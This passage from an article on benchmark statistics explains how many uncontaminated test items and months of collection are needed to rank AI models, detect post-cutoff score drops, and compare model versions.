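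Combining separate benchmarks also provides more questions. Wang proposes dividing the gap between two models on each benchmark by its standard error, adding the results and dividing by the square root of the number of benchmarks. A model that leads by 1.25 standard errors on each of five independent benchmarks has a combined lead of 2.8 standard errors. Again, the extra precision applies to a broader claim, that the model is better on average, and it may not be better at the particular task a reader cares about.

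### Window lengths for three uses

The table assumes 50 independent items a month, a paired disagreement rate of 0.2 and five runs per model, with the variance split evenly between items and runs. The last two rows use different variances, explained below. All rows use 80% power and a 5% significance level.

| Use | Gap to detect | Items | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models from different tiers | 10 points | 90 | 2 |
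| Tiers among ten models, all pairs | 10 points | 190 | 4 |
| Two close leaders | 5 points | 370 | 7 to 8 |
| Two close leaders | 3 points | 1,040 | 21 |
| Five close leaders, all pairs | 5 points | 630 | 13 |
| An unchanged model on early and late items | 10 points | 230 in each period | 5 in each |
| A new version of the same model, on the same items | 5 points | 140 | 3 |

For **telling tiers apart**, a window of about four months is reasonable. Models at least 10 points apart count as different tiers, and closer models stay unranked. The window can include some items older than the newest model's cutoff, provided that contamination doesn't favour one model by several points. If many tasks come from the same projects, the window should be a month or so longer.

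Collecting enough clean items to order two leaders 5 points apart takes seven or eight months, and ordering five leaders takes more than a year. Few new models will have that many clean items while they are still leading. Adding older items enlarges the sample, but contamination could bias the comparison by more than 3 points, and no window length removes that possible bias. Unless a benchmark can collect several hundred clean items within a few weeks, its maintainers should usually list close leaders as tied. A reader who has to choose one model can accept a 95% chance of getting the order right, which takes about 130 items for a 5-point gap and 360 for a 3-point gap with five runs.

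**Tracking one model over time** can mean testing an unchanged model on newer items to see whether its score falls after its training cutoff. The early and late items are different, so the comparison is unpaired. For a model that solves about 60% of items, detecting a 10-point fall takes about 230 items in each period, and detecting a 5-point fall takes about 900. The calculation assumes that the items in both periods are equally hard. Comparing the model's fall with that of other models, including some with later cutoffs, partly checks this assumption.

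The items should stay the same when testing whether a new version of a model or agent is better or worse than the last. Wang compared training runs whose item-sampling error was about a sixth of their run-to-run error. If the two versions are as closely related as those runs, 140 fixed items with five runs can detect a 5-point change, as can about 35 items with 36 runs. Three months of items are therefore enough to start with, but the maintainers should replace them once a new version's training data could include them, and run the old and new versions together on the replacements.
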